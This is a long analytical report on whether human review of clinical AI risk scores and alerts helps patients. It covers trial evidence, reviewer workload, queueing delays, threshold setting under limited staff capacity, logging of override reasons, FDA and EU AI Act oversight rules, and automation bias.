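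Suppose that without visible alerts 2.7% of patients would die in the early months and 3.5% in the later months, and that visible alerts prevent 15% of these deaths. If four-fifths of the silent-alert patients come from the early months and four-fifths of the visible-alert patients come from the later months, both groups have a death rate of about 2.85%. A simple comparison of the two groups would then show almost no benefit, even though the alerts saved lives.

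So the adjusted result is plausible, but it depends heavily on whether the researchers' model accounted properly for the pandemic. The alerts may also have caused harm. Patients who triggered a visible alert were more likely to be given new antibiotics (81% compared with 72%), and *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, often follows antibiotics. More careful review of the alerts might have prevented some unnecessary prescriptions, though the trial wasn't designed to test that.

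Nurses acknowledged the visible alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. For at least a quarter of these patients, there is no sign that a doctor reviewed the alert, and staff who acknowledged an alert may not have thought about it. SCREEN compares alerts that staff could see with alerts they couldn't, so its result combines the effect of the software with the effect of the people who checked its alerts.

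### What a trial of the reviewer would take

To separate the two, a hospital system could randomly assign alerts either to a nurse for screening or straight to the treating team, and keep everything after that the same for both groups. Kaiser already has the software, remote nurses and rapid response teams this would require.

The analysis would have to include every patient who triggered an alert, even if the nurse stopped it. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing only the patients she thought were in danger with everyone who triggered an alert in the other group, and her patients would look worse off because she had correctly picked out the sicker ones. The researchers would also need to record what happened to the patients whose alerts she stopped, since wrongly stopping an alert is the main way screening could kill someone.

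The number of patients a trial would need depends on how much difference a reviewer makes. In Kaiser's programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert. If screening changed that rate by a tenth, a trial would need about 16,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Kaiser's 19 hospitals had about 12,000 stays a year in which a patient reached the threshold, so a trial there could finish in well under two years. If screening changed the rate by only a twentieth, the trial would need about 65,000 patients and more than five years.

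Trials of that size are possible. The CONCERN trial included about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch, though it fed nurses' documentation into the model instead of asking a nurse to review its output. A smaller trial could still measure how quickly patients were treated and how many false alarms reached the ward. If screening changed neither, it probably would not be saving lives.

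## How much time and capacity does review take?

Staff who review risk scores say it takes a lot of time, but few of the studies covered so far measured how long. The burden of a review step also depends on how many scores arrive, how quickly someone must look at them, and what the reviewer would otherwise be doing.

### What staff say about the work

For *Implementing Risk Stratification in Primary Care*, Wagner, Hall and colleagues (2019) interviewed 34 people at 15 practices in Oregon and Colorado. Most were care managers or administrators, and five were physicians. Five practices used software to assign the risk scores, five had staff assign them by hand, usually from a list of criteria, and five combined the two methods.

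Staff at the manual practices found the work slow and hard to fit into the day. One physician called it "hours of work" and said the problem was getting clinicians to sit down and do it well. He said keeping the list up to date was also a lot of work, because patients' risks change.

The total time depends as much on how often a practice repeats the exercise as on the time spent per patient. Five of the 15 practices scored their patients monthly, and two did so twice a year. If a practice with 8,000 patients spent one minute on each, one pass would take about 133 hours. Two passes a year would take about 267 hours, and monthly passes would take about 1,600 hours a year, most of a full-time job.

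Staff at the hybrid practices also said the human part took time, but they thought it was worthwhile because the scores gave a truer picture of each patient. One coordinator, whose practice had given up its hybrid method when it changed its records software, had used both methods and called the combination "by far the most useful". These comments are evidence that staff valued the review, but not that the scores were more accurate. In Dorr and colleagues' six practices, staff who were more confident in their scores did not have better ones.

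Automated scoring takes staff time too. At one practice, staff could record an emergency visit in three ways, so every three or four months someone ran a report to find the wrong entries and reminded everyone which way was correct. A fair estimate of the time review takes would leave out the work a practice has to do anyway to keep its data usable.

Wagner and colleagues don't report how many minutes review takes, and their sample probably leaves out the practices that would find it hardest. The practices that declined an interview tended to be small and rural, and most said they had no time.

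Some managers gave clinicians a short list of patients to review each day. This doesn't reduce the total work, but ten patients are easier to fit between appointments than several hundred. Elsewhere, medical assistants assigned a first score and a clinician then checked it, which shifts part of the work to lower-paid staff.

### Minutes per patient

The length of a review depends mainly on how much of the record the reviewer reads. In *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*, participants checked alerts about patients who measure their own vital signs at home. They spent about 30 seconds on each alert from a simple algorithm and 34 seconds on each from a more advanced one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the simple algorithm issued many more alerts, so reviewing them took 149 minutes in total, compared with 80 minutes for the advanced one. A hospital may therefore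 save more time by reducing the number of alerts than by speeding up each review.

Reading a whole record takes much longer. Clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated primary care record, and the slowest reading took 20 minutes. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians took an average of 24 minutes 20 seconds to review each complex patient's records.

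None of these studies timed a clinician reviewing a risk score, and AHRQ doesn't say how long Kaiser's remote nurses spend on a chart. Judging by the times the studies do report, the three minutes assumed earlier for Mr Doyle's nurse would be enough to glance at his diagnoses and prescriptions, but not to read several years of notes or ask him about his insulin. The reviews most likely to turn up missing context also take the longest.

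AI can shorten the reading, but the measured saving is small so far. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* compared 17 clinicians before and after they got software that summarises patients' notes. Their average review time per visit fell about 9%, from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The clinicians who had spent longest on review saved the most, which suggests summaries might help more with complicated patients.

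*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger saving. Google's AMIE system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 simulated text consultations, then wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician reviewed the note, edited it and decided whether to send the advice to the patient. This took the physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing notes written by other clinicians, probably because the AI's notes were wordier.

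AMIE saved time by doing an interview that a physician would otherwise have done, but a risk score usually replaces nothing a clinician was already doing, so reviewing the score is extra work. The physicians' edits also rarely improved the AI's diagnoses. Independent raters judged the diagnoses no better after editing in 93% of cases, including 22% in which they were worse.

Reviewing a score could make up for the time it takes by preventing unnecessary work later, but in the Danish trial, nurses who could adjust the score took only about 1% fewer sets of measurements.

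### An estimate for OHSU

Clinicians at OHSU reviewed 47,940 scores in the second half of 2018. Assuming each review took one minute, they spent 799 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. They changed about one score in seven, which works out to about seven minutes of review per changed score.

Review may have felt like little work to each clinician. The nine clinicians OHSU's researchers interviewed were responsible for 3,029 scores, or about 337 each, which would take each of them less than six hours at that pace. Adjusting scores during appointments, when they already had the chart open, would take even less time.

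The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that each review takes one minute. If clinicians had spent 7 minutes 8 seconds reading the record for each review, the total would have been about 5,700 hours, or 50 minutes per change.

After adjustment, OHSU's top tier contained about 71 more of the patients who were later hospitalized. At one minute per review, that is about 11 hours of clinicians' time for each additional patient, and lowering the threshold would have put some of them in the top tier without review. In the same 799 hours, staff could have made nearly 4,800 ten-minute phone calls to patients. Nobody has tested whether the reviews or the calls would prevent more admissions, but a clinic with too few care managers should consider the calls first.

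### Paying for someone to be available

Reviewing alerts on hospital wards may take up staff time mainly because a reviewer has to be on duty at all times. *What do we do after the pilot is done?* reports that Kaiser's programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or fewer than two an hour in total. If a remote nurse spent ten minutes on each alert (an invented figure), the reviews would take about 2,700 hours a year, but someone has to be on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year.

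A single hospital would need cover day and night for about two of these alerts a day. Sharing the remote nurses among 21 hospitals greatly reduces the staff time needed per alert, but the nurses who respond at the bedside can't be shared. Kaiser's 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital provide 168 hours a week if each works 40, which is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, without allowing for holidays. That nurse also uses the time between alerts to visit high-risk patients who have not triggered one.

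Hospitals that can't pay for this tend to add alerts to the work of existing staff. In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, nurses responded to 58 of the 78 alerts generated by wearable sensors. Ward staff said the obstacles included poor staffing and sudden changes to their work.

A drawback of sharing reviewers is that they may not know the patient. One nurse in *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* said that when she covered for colleagues and got alerts about patients she had never met, "I just did the bare minimum." A clinic that wants reviewers to add context may have to accept a less efficient rota that keeps them with patients they know.

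### How delay builds up

Imagine a hospital where one nurse screens every alert before it reaches the ward. She can review six an hour, and four arrive. She seems to have plenty of time, since she is busy for only 40 minutes of an average hour. But sometimes three alerts arrive together, or one chart takes half an hour, and a queue forms. If both arrivals and review times are random, the mean delay from the alert to the end of the review is

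1 / (reviews per hour − alerts per hour) = 1 / (6 − 4) = 0.5 hours.

The average alert therefore waits 20 minutes and then takes 10 minutes to review. If the hospital lowers its threshold and alerts increase by 40%, to 5.6 per hour, the mean delay including review increases fivefold, to 1 / (6 − 5.6), or 2.5 hours.

A second nurse taking alerts from the same queue would reduce the delay from 2.5 hours to about 13 minutes. With two nurses, the delay is 1 / (6 × (1 − *u*²)) hours, where *u* is the share of time each nurse is busy (5.6 / 12, or 47%).

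| Alerts per hour | Share of time one nurse is busy | Mean delay, one nurse | Mean delay, two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 5.6 | 93% | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 13 minutes |

With two nurses, each would be idle for more than half of her shift, and that idle time keeps the delay short. A manager who looked only at how busy the nurses were might cut the second post. With only one nurse, the queue would keep growing if six or more alerts arrived each hour.

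The two nurses could instead each cover half of the wards. Each would then get 2.8 alerts an hour, and the mean delay would be about 19 minutes, six minutes longer than if they shared all the alerts, because one nurse may be idle while the other has a queue. The longer delay may be acceptable in return for a reviewer who knows her wards.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate day and night.
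- Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long.
- The nurse takes alerts in order, has no other duties and never takes a break.
- The system has been running long enough for the average to settle, which at 5.6 alerts an hour would take days.

A nurse who started every shift with an empty queue would have shorter delays than the table shows. But software like Kaiser's calculates scores once an hour, so alerts may arrive in batches, which would lengthen the delays.

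### Why long reviews cause long waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, use a more general formula that works for any mixture of short and long reviews. It is a standard result in queueing theory, and they apply it to people who check the output of AI systems. The mean wait before a review starts is

*u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × mean review time,

where *u* is the share of the time the reviewer is busy and *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The first factor rises steeply as the reviewer gets close to being busy all the time. The second depends only on how much the review times vary.

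In the example with 5.6 alerts an hour, the first factor is 14. Exponential review times have a *c*² of 1, so the wait is 14 × 1 × 10 = 140 minutes, and the ten-minute review brings the total delay to 150 minutes. If every review took exactly ten minutes, *c*² would be 0 and the wait would be 70 minutes.

Suppose nine reviews out of ten take five minutes, and the tenth takes 55 because the nurse rings the patient's family. The mean is still ten minutes, but *c*² is 2.25 and the wait rises to about 228 minutes. The call may be the most valuable thing the nurse does all day, but it delays every patient further back in the queue. The hospital could reduce this problem by passing such cases to a second person, or by alerting the ward before the nurse makes the call.

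The nurse also has a good reason to hurry when under pressure. At 5.6 alerts an hour, cutting the average review from ten minutes to nine would reduce the mean delay from 2.5 hours to 56 minutes. Lengthening it to ten and a half minutes would raise the delay to almost nine hours. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should check fewer cases, and check them less thoroughly, as the queue grows. Their result is mathematical and describes an ideal reviewer rather than observed nurses, but it means that a hospital shouldn't expect the same quality of review on a busy night as in a quiet pilot study.

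### How much delay is too much?

Kaiser's model estimates the risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours, so a delay of 2.5 hours would use up at least a fifth of the warning time, and all of it for patients who deteriorate in the first hour or two.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest alerts wait. In the one-nurse example, the share of alerts delayed by more than *t* hours is e^(−*t*/mean delay). Kaiser's limit for the whole response is three hours from the alert. With four alerts an hour, about 0.25% would still be with the screening nurse at that point. With 5.6 alerts an hour, 30% would be, and the ward would not yet have heard about any of them.

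The nurse could take the highest scores first instead of working through the alerts in order. Radiology departments already use software this way, to move urgent scans up the list. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) found that such software significantly shortened the wait for reports on scans showing a blood clot in the lung when the department was busy, but had little effect when it was quiet, since reordering only helps when there is a queue. A queueing model had predicted this pattern, which is some evidence that such models describe real clinics reasonably well.

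Reviewing patients in order of risk score puts those with the highest scores first, so a patient whose danger only a person would recognise may wait at the back of the queue.

Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts by limiting repeat alerts for the same patient. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of paediatric intensive care, tested rules that block further alerts for a patient for 12 or 24 hours after an alert. Reviewers then don't have to look at the same child every hour, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses the first alert may not get another for that child until the next day.

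### Flagging more patients than staff can check

In the queue example, the nurse eventually reviews every alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when staff can't get to everyone in time and ignore some alerts.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and staff can check 20 of them. If the software flags a patient, there is a 60% chance that someone asks for a check. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance, perhaps because a relative is worried. The patients' probabilities of needing care are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the software ranks the patients perfectly by this probability. When there are more than 20 requests, staff pick 20 at random.

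| Patients flagged | Requests for flagged patients | Requests for unflagged patients | Checks carried out | Checked patients who need care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 18 | 7 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 24 | 6 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0 | 20 | 10.0 |

Chan and colleagues work through the first four thresholds, and the last row and column follow from the same assumptions. If the software flags only the top 10%, five checks go unused. Flagging the top 20% produces exactly 20 requests, but eight of them are for unflagged patients, who on average have only a 40% chance of needing care. Flagging the top 30% does slightly better because the extra requests displace some of those eight.

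Beyond that point, the newly flagged patients are less likely to need care than the average patient already requesting a check, and they start to take places from sicker people. If the software flags everyone, staff do no better than if they had picked 20 of the 100 patients at random.

The best policy in this model is to flag at least enough patients to fill the available checks, and to flag more only while that raises the average need among the requests. Thresholds from 20% to 40% give almost the same result in this example. Leaving checks unused is much worse than flagging somewhat too many patients. Crowding out becomes more serious when only a few patients are ill, as with sepsis.

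### The sepsis simulation

Chan and colleagues then simulated a sepsis alert using records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A physician assistant covers about 200 patients in an eight-hour shift and can check only some of them. They varied the capacity from 10 to 100 checks per shift and counted how many patients who were about to develop sepsis were checked.

They compared the best threshold for each capacity with two fixed thresholds that a hospital might choose from accuracy figures alone: flagging the top 20% of patients (66% sensitivity) or the top 40% (78% sensitivity). At some capacities, the fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. Making up a 40% loss would require about 67% more checks.

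When the assistant can make only ten checks in a shift, higher sensitivity can lead to fewer patients getting help. Flagging the top 20% generates about 40 requests, which cover 43% of the patients with sepsis. She can check a quarter of those requests, so she reaches about 11% of the patients with sepsis. Flagging the top 40% generates about 60 requests, which cover 49%, but she can check only a sixth of them and reaches about 8%. With so few checks, the best threshold for Epic's commercial model, which the hospitals were considering, flagged only the top 8%, or 16 of 200 patients.

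Capacity also affected which model was better. Epic's model had a higher AUC (0.826) than a second model that the researchers trained (0.806), but with 10 to 30 checks per shift, the second model found 13% more patients with sepsis on average, and up to 23% more. AUC measures performance across all thresholds, including many that a hospital with so few checks would never use. A hospital that can check only a few patients should therefore compare models on the patients they rank highest.

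The 40% loss is the worst case. The top-20% threshold produces 40 requests, so it is about right when the assistant can do 40 checks. The response rates of 10% and 60% are estimates from a doctor at the hospital, not measurements. The simulation counts timely checks, so we can't use it to estimate how many deaths a better threshold would prevent.

Another important assumption is that the assistant chooses among requests at random. If the assistant always checked the highest-scoring patients first, low-risk requests would no longer crowd out high-risk ones, and the hospital could safely flag many more people. A nurse could have the same effect by reviewing each request and picking out the sickest patients, but this would take time from other work, possibly from the checks themselves.

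The basic model also assumes that staff are no more likely to ask about an unflagged patient who is ill than about one who is well. This assumption is too pessimistic if clinicians have information that the software lacks. Chan and colleagues show that when staff tend to ask about sicker unflagged patients, crowding out is less of a problem and the software should flag fewer patients. So a hospital with observant nurses should set a higher threshold than one where nobody asks for a check unless the software prompts them.

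The same reasoning applies to Mrs Hale's practice, which chose its threshold to match the 100 patients its care manager can follow. If only 60 of them accept help, the care manager has 40 free places. Unless doctors' referrals fill those places, the practice should lower its threshold, and Mrs Hale, at 27%, might then get her call without anyone reviewing her score.

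## Does review make risk assessment more transparent?

Review can make a patient's risk level easier or harder to explain, depending mostly on whether the reviewer writes down a reason. The answer also depends on which of three things people mean by transparency, since a clinic can have any one without the others. They may mean that they understand how the model reached its score, that they can find out who changed the score and why, or only that staff feel confident in the result.

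The model that scored Mrs Hale is easy to understand because anyone with its weights can recalculate her 27%. Her nurse's review doesn't make it any easier to understand. If the nurse had moved Mrs Hale into the high-risk group without giving a reason, nobody else could say why she was there, even though they could still understand the model.

At Penn Medicine, a clinician could explain her own change to a score but not the proprietary score she had started from. A reviewer can't make up for a model whose workings are secret. Software can help by listing the inputs that counted most, as the TREWS sepsis alert does, though whether such explanations help reviewers catch errors is a separate question.

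### One change, logged two ways

Suppose the practice nurse raises Mr Doyle's score and the software stores the entry "28% changed to 38%, practice nurse, 12 May." An auditor can work out the 28% from the model's weights, but not the other ten points. Without review, the auditor could have reconstructed the whole score, so the unexplained change has made Mr Doyle's risk level less transparent. The auditor can ask the nurse why she changed it, but only if she still works there and remembers that chart among several hundred.

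Suppose the entry continues: "Told me by phone he has not injected insulin since his wife died in March. Raised by the maximum allowed. I think his real risk is higher." The auditor can check this against a blood sugar test, and Mr Doyle can correct the entry if the nurse misunderstood him. A colleague can also tell from the last two sentences that 38% is the highest score the ten-point limit allowed, and that the nurse's own estimate is higher.

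The reason also lets a colleague undo the change later. If Mr Doyle starts injecting his insulin again in July, the extra ten points should be removed. With only the first entry, a colleague who knew he was taking his insulin would not know that this was a reason to lower his score.

### What a usable entry contains

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog, which software would create every time a medical model runs. It has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, who or what ran it, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the output, the outcome and any feedback from users. Staff or software can add the outcome and feedback when they become available.

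MedLog describes a run of the model, so a reviewer's change has no field of its own and would have to go under feedback or clinical actions. A clinic with a review step needs more detail than that. A usable entry would contain:

- the patient, and the time the model computed the score
- the model's version and the threshold in force that day
- the inputs, including how old each one was and which were missing
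- both the computed score and the final score
- the reviewer's name and role, and when she opened and closed the case
- the reason, stated as a fact about the patient, and how the reviewer knows it
- a date on which the change lapses unless someone renews it
- what staff did next, and what happened to the patient

Software can fill in nearly all of this, leaving the nurse to type the reason and choose a date. If that took 20 seconds per score, explaining the roughly 6,900 scores that OHSU's clinicians changed would have taken about 38 hours, or about 5% of the 799 hours estimated earlier for the reviews.

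The reviewer's name may be less useful on a ward than in a family practice. Noori and colleagues note that decisions are harder to attribute to one clinician in hospital, where teams share the work.

Records from a trial of MedLog helped an intensive care unit in Bern examine its doctors' complaint that its early-warning model, BEACON, raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. Across 212 admissions, 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour. These alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those whose circulation or breathing later failed, so they did little to distinguish the two groups. The unit stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians.

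The log also revealed a fault in BEACON. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, its risk estimates fell as the latest laboratory results got older. A doctor can't notice this pattern from a single score, but she might question a reassuring score if she could see that the last results were 22 hours old. The entry should therefore include the age of each input.

### What clinicians write when software asks for a reason

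Reviewers who are given a box for reasons may not use it well. Drug alerts, which warn prescribers about problems such as allergies and duplicate prescriptions, are a discouraging example. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two and a half years of these alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts, or 95%, and had to choose an option from a menu each time.

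| Reason recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| Free text | 0.3% |
| Other menu options | 5.4% |

The two most common options accounted for 81% of the overrides, and neither gave a reason. "Physician approved override" repeats what the log already shows. Of the free-text entries, 68% were nonsense, such as one letter typed repeatedly. That left about 4,300 readable explanations, or one for every thousand overrides.

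The physicians had some excuse, because the software produced more than three alerts for every drug they ordered for an inpatient, and four-fifths of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. Most of the overrides also seem to have been sensible. Two clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate.

But the pharmacists could do this because the records contained enough information to judge the decision. If the practice nurse doesn't write down that Mr Doyle has stopped his insulin, nobody can work it out from his chart later.

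Even when clinicians actually choose a reason from a menu, it may explain little about their decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", chosen for 44% of overrides. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate.

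*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found much the same with an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These plans don't explain what was wrong with the alert, and an auditor would have to check whether the clinician carried them out. The free-text comments were more useful. In some, clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

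*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before" among the common reasons for overriding alerts. The second is a fact about the patient that someone else can check. A menu for risk scores could consist mainly of such facts, for example "has stopped a medicine", "has lost a carer" or "a relative already manages the care", each with a line for details.

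Reviewers of risk scores may give better reasons for their changes than prescribers responding to drug alerts. A drug alert interrupts a doctor during other work, whereas a nurse reviewing scores has set aside time for it and has far fewer changes to explain.

### Decisions that leave no reason behind

A clinician can override an alert by doing nothing. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* describes hospital wards where abnormal vital signs were supposed to trigger a call for help. Almost half of the patients had such a trigger within 24 hours. Staff could change the limits for a particular patient, which left a record on the chart, but it was more common for them not to call. A log that contains only formal overrides would miss these decisions, so it should include every alert.

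The recorded reason may also not be the real one. In *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, a focus group study, participants said physicians sometimes changed a patient's limits inappropriately to prevent further calls. Nurses unhappy with the medical response would call repeatedly, and one said they would "keep calling it until they change it". Someone unfamiliar with the case would probably assume from the chart that the new limits were normal for that patient.

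Requiring a reason wouldn't stop this, because a doctor can always type "normal for this patient". An auditor would have more evidence if the log showed how many calls came before the doctor changed the limits and whether the doctor had examined the patient. One nurse in the study wanted patients with several calls to get a proper review instead of spending 48 hours on altered limits. If altered limits expired after a few hours, someone would have to reassess the patient.

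### Whether the patient finds out

Alsaidan and colleagues studied what physicians recorded but did not examine what patients were told. Patients who don't know that a log entry exists can't use it to contest a decision, however good the entry is.

Suppose the nurse lowers a man's score from 33% to 25% because his daughter lives with him and looks after his medicines, when in fact she moved out in June. He would see at once that the reason was wrong, but he never hears about it. Patients usually learn that something has happened when their scores go up, because the care manager rings them, but they get no call when their scores go down.

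If a practice can't tell everyone, it should therefore start with the patients a reviewer moved out of the high-risk group. The nurse in the earlier example moved 20 patients down, so this would mean 20 short letters or calls. Some patients might find the news confusing. Reviewers might also write less frankly if they knew patients would read their reasons, although a reason that a nurse would be embarrassed to show the patient may be a bad reason for changing the score.

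### Confidence in the scores

Staff seem to trust risk scores more when people contribute to them. Ross, Sachdeva and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of Risk Stratification Workflows in Primary Care*, sent a survey to 148 people at primary care practices in the programme that preceded CPC+. They received 100 replies from 37 practices, nearly half of them from care managers or coordinators. The researchers combined answers to several questions, such as whether staff agreed with their scores and had confidence in the method, into one rating from 1 to 9, and did the same for opinions of the care management that followed.

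| How the practice scored patients | Rating of risk scoring | Rating of care management |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Computer plus adjudication | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Human review alone | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Human review alone, in which clinicians assign the score from their own judgement, was rated 1.6 points above computer scores (95% CI 0.5 to 2.8). Adjudication was rated 0.9 points above them, but this difference could be due to chance (95% CI −0.3 to 2.0). At most 17 of the 100 respondents used computer scores alone, so any comparison with that group is rough.

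These ratings measure trust. The most trusted method was also the hardest for an outsider to examine, since a doctor who assigns a score from intuition need not record any calculation. If the survey had measured transparency as the ability to reconstruct a decision, human review alone should probably have come last.

The ratings also do not measure accuracy. Ross and colleagues did not compare them with patient outcomes, and in Dorr and colleagues' later study the more confident practices did not have more accurate scores. Many respondents had also helped create the process they were rating, and a care manager who has spent weeks scoring patients by hand may well rate that work favorably.

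The type of practice could also explain some of the difference. Staff at small and independent practices were more confident in their scores, perhaps because everyone involved could easily talk to one another. If those practices also relied more on human review, some of the confidence that seems to come from review would be due to their size.

Trust still matters in practice, because staff may ignore a score they don't believe. But the survey provides only weak evidence that trust in the scores improves the care itself. Practices with adjudicated scores rated their care management slightly lower than practices with computer scores did, though that difference could also be due to chance.

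### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation affects whether the software counts as a medical device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of that category, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) regulates medical devices. To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

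1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. This applies even if the software is proprietary. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because it doesn't disclose which inputs it uses or which variables influenced its recommendation.

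Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the developer explains it. The FDA reasons that a clinician making such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define "time-critical".

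The FDA's examples give some idea of which software it regulates as a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device. So is software that warns of deterioration using hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and Kaiser's hourly score resembles this kind. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if it otherwise meets the criteria. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

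Mrs Hale's score predicts a year ahead, so it seems closer to the cardiovascular program. But the FDA also gives the example of software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from information such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA considers this software time-critical but doesn't say how far ahead it predicts. A developer whose score predicts a week or a month ahead would have trouble knowing which example to follow.

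The fourth criterion concerns what developers intend the software to let clinicians do. Software can meet it even if the clinic that buys it never asks anyone to review a score, and hiring a nurse to check every sepsis alert doesn't exempt a hospital's alert software from regulation. The guidance is non-binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it.

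Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't specify how long a review must last or what a reviewer must look at, and it doesn't require reviewers to record a reason for an override. It sets the number of reviewers only for certain biometric systems, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification, with exceptions for uses such as policing. That rule doesn't cover clinical risk scores.

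These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

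Some risk scores may stay outside Article 14 for longer. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may matter for public hospitals. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

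The Omnibus also rewrote the Act's rule on training. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so this rule doesn't set a minimum standard of knowledge for reviewers either.

Suppose a nurse confirms 400 scores in 20 minutes, or one every three seconds. The software could still meet the FDA's fourth criterion, because it would still allow a proper review. Under Article 14, an authority might have to decide whether three seconds can count as effective oversight. A hospital can act before then if its log records when reviewers open and close each case, by counting how many scores they confirm within a few seconds. It could also set a minimum review time, but a nurse could meet it by leaving the chart open while doing something else.

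## Why do reviewers miss errors?

A nurse who confirms a score every three seconds has no time to find an error, but clinicians in experiments miss many errors even when they have several minutes per case and know someone will mark their answers. The likely causes include automation bias, time pressure, the rarity of errors and loss of skill. Few of the experiments used risk scores, so some results apply much better than others to Mr Doyle's nurse.

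### Automation bias

Reviewers tend to look for less information of their own once they have seen an answer. Clinicians also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Mr Doyle's score is hard to check because his missed injections aren't in his record.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial testing whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

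| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

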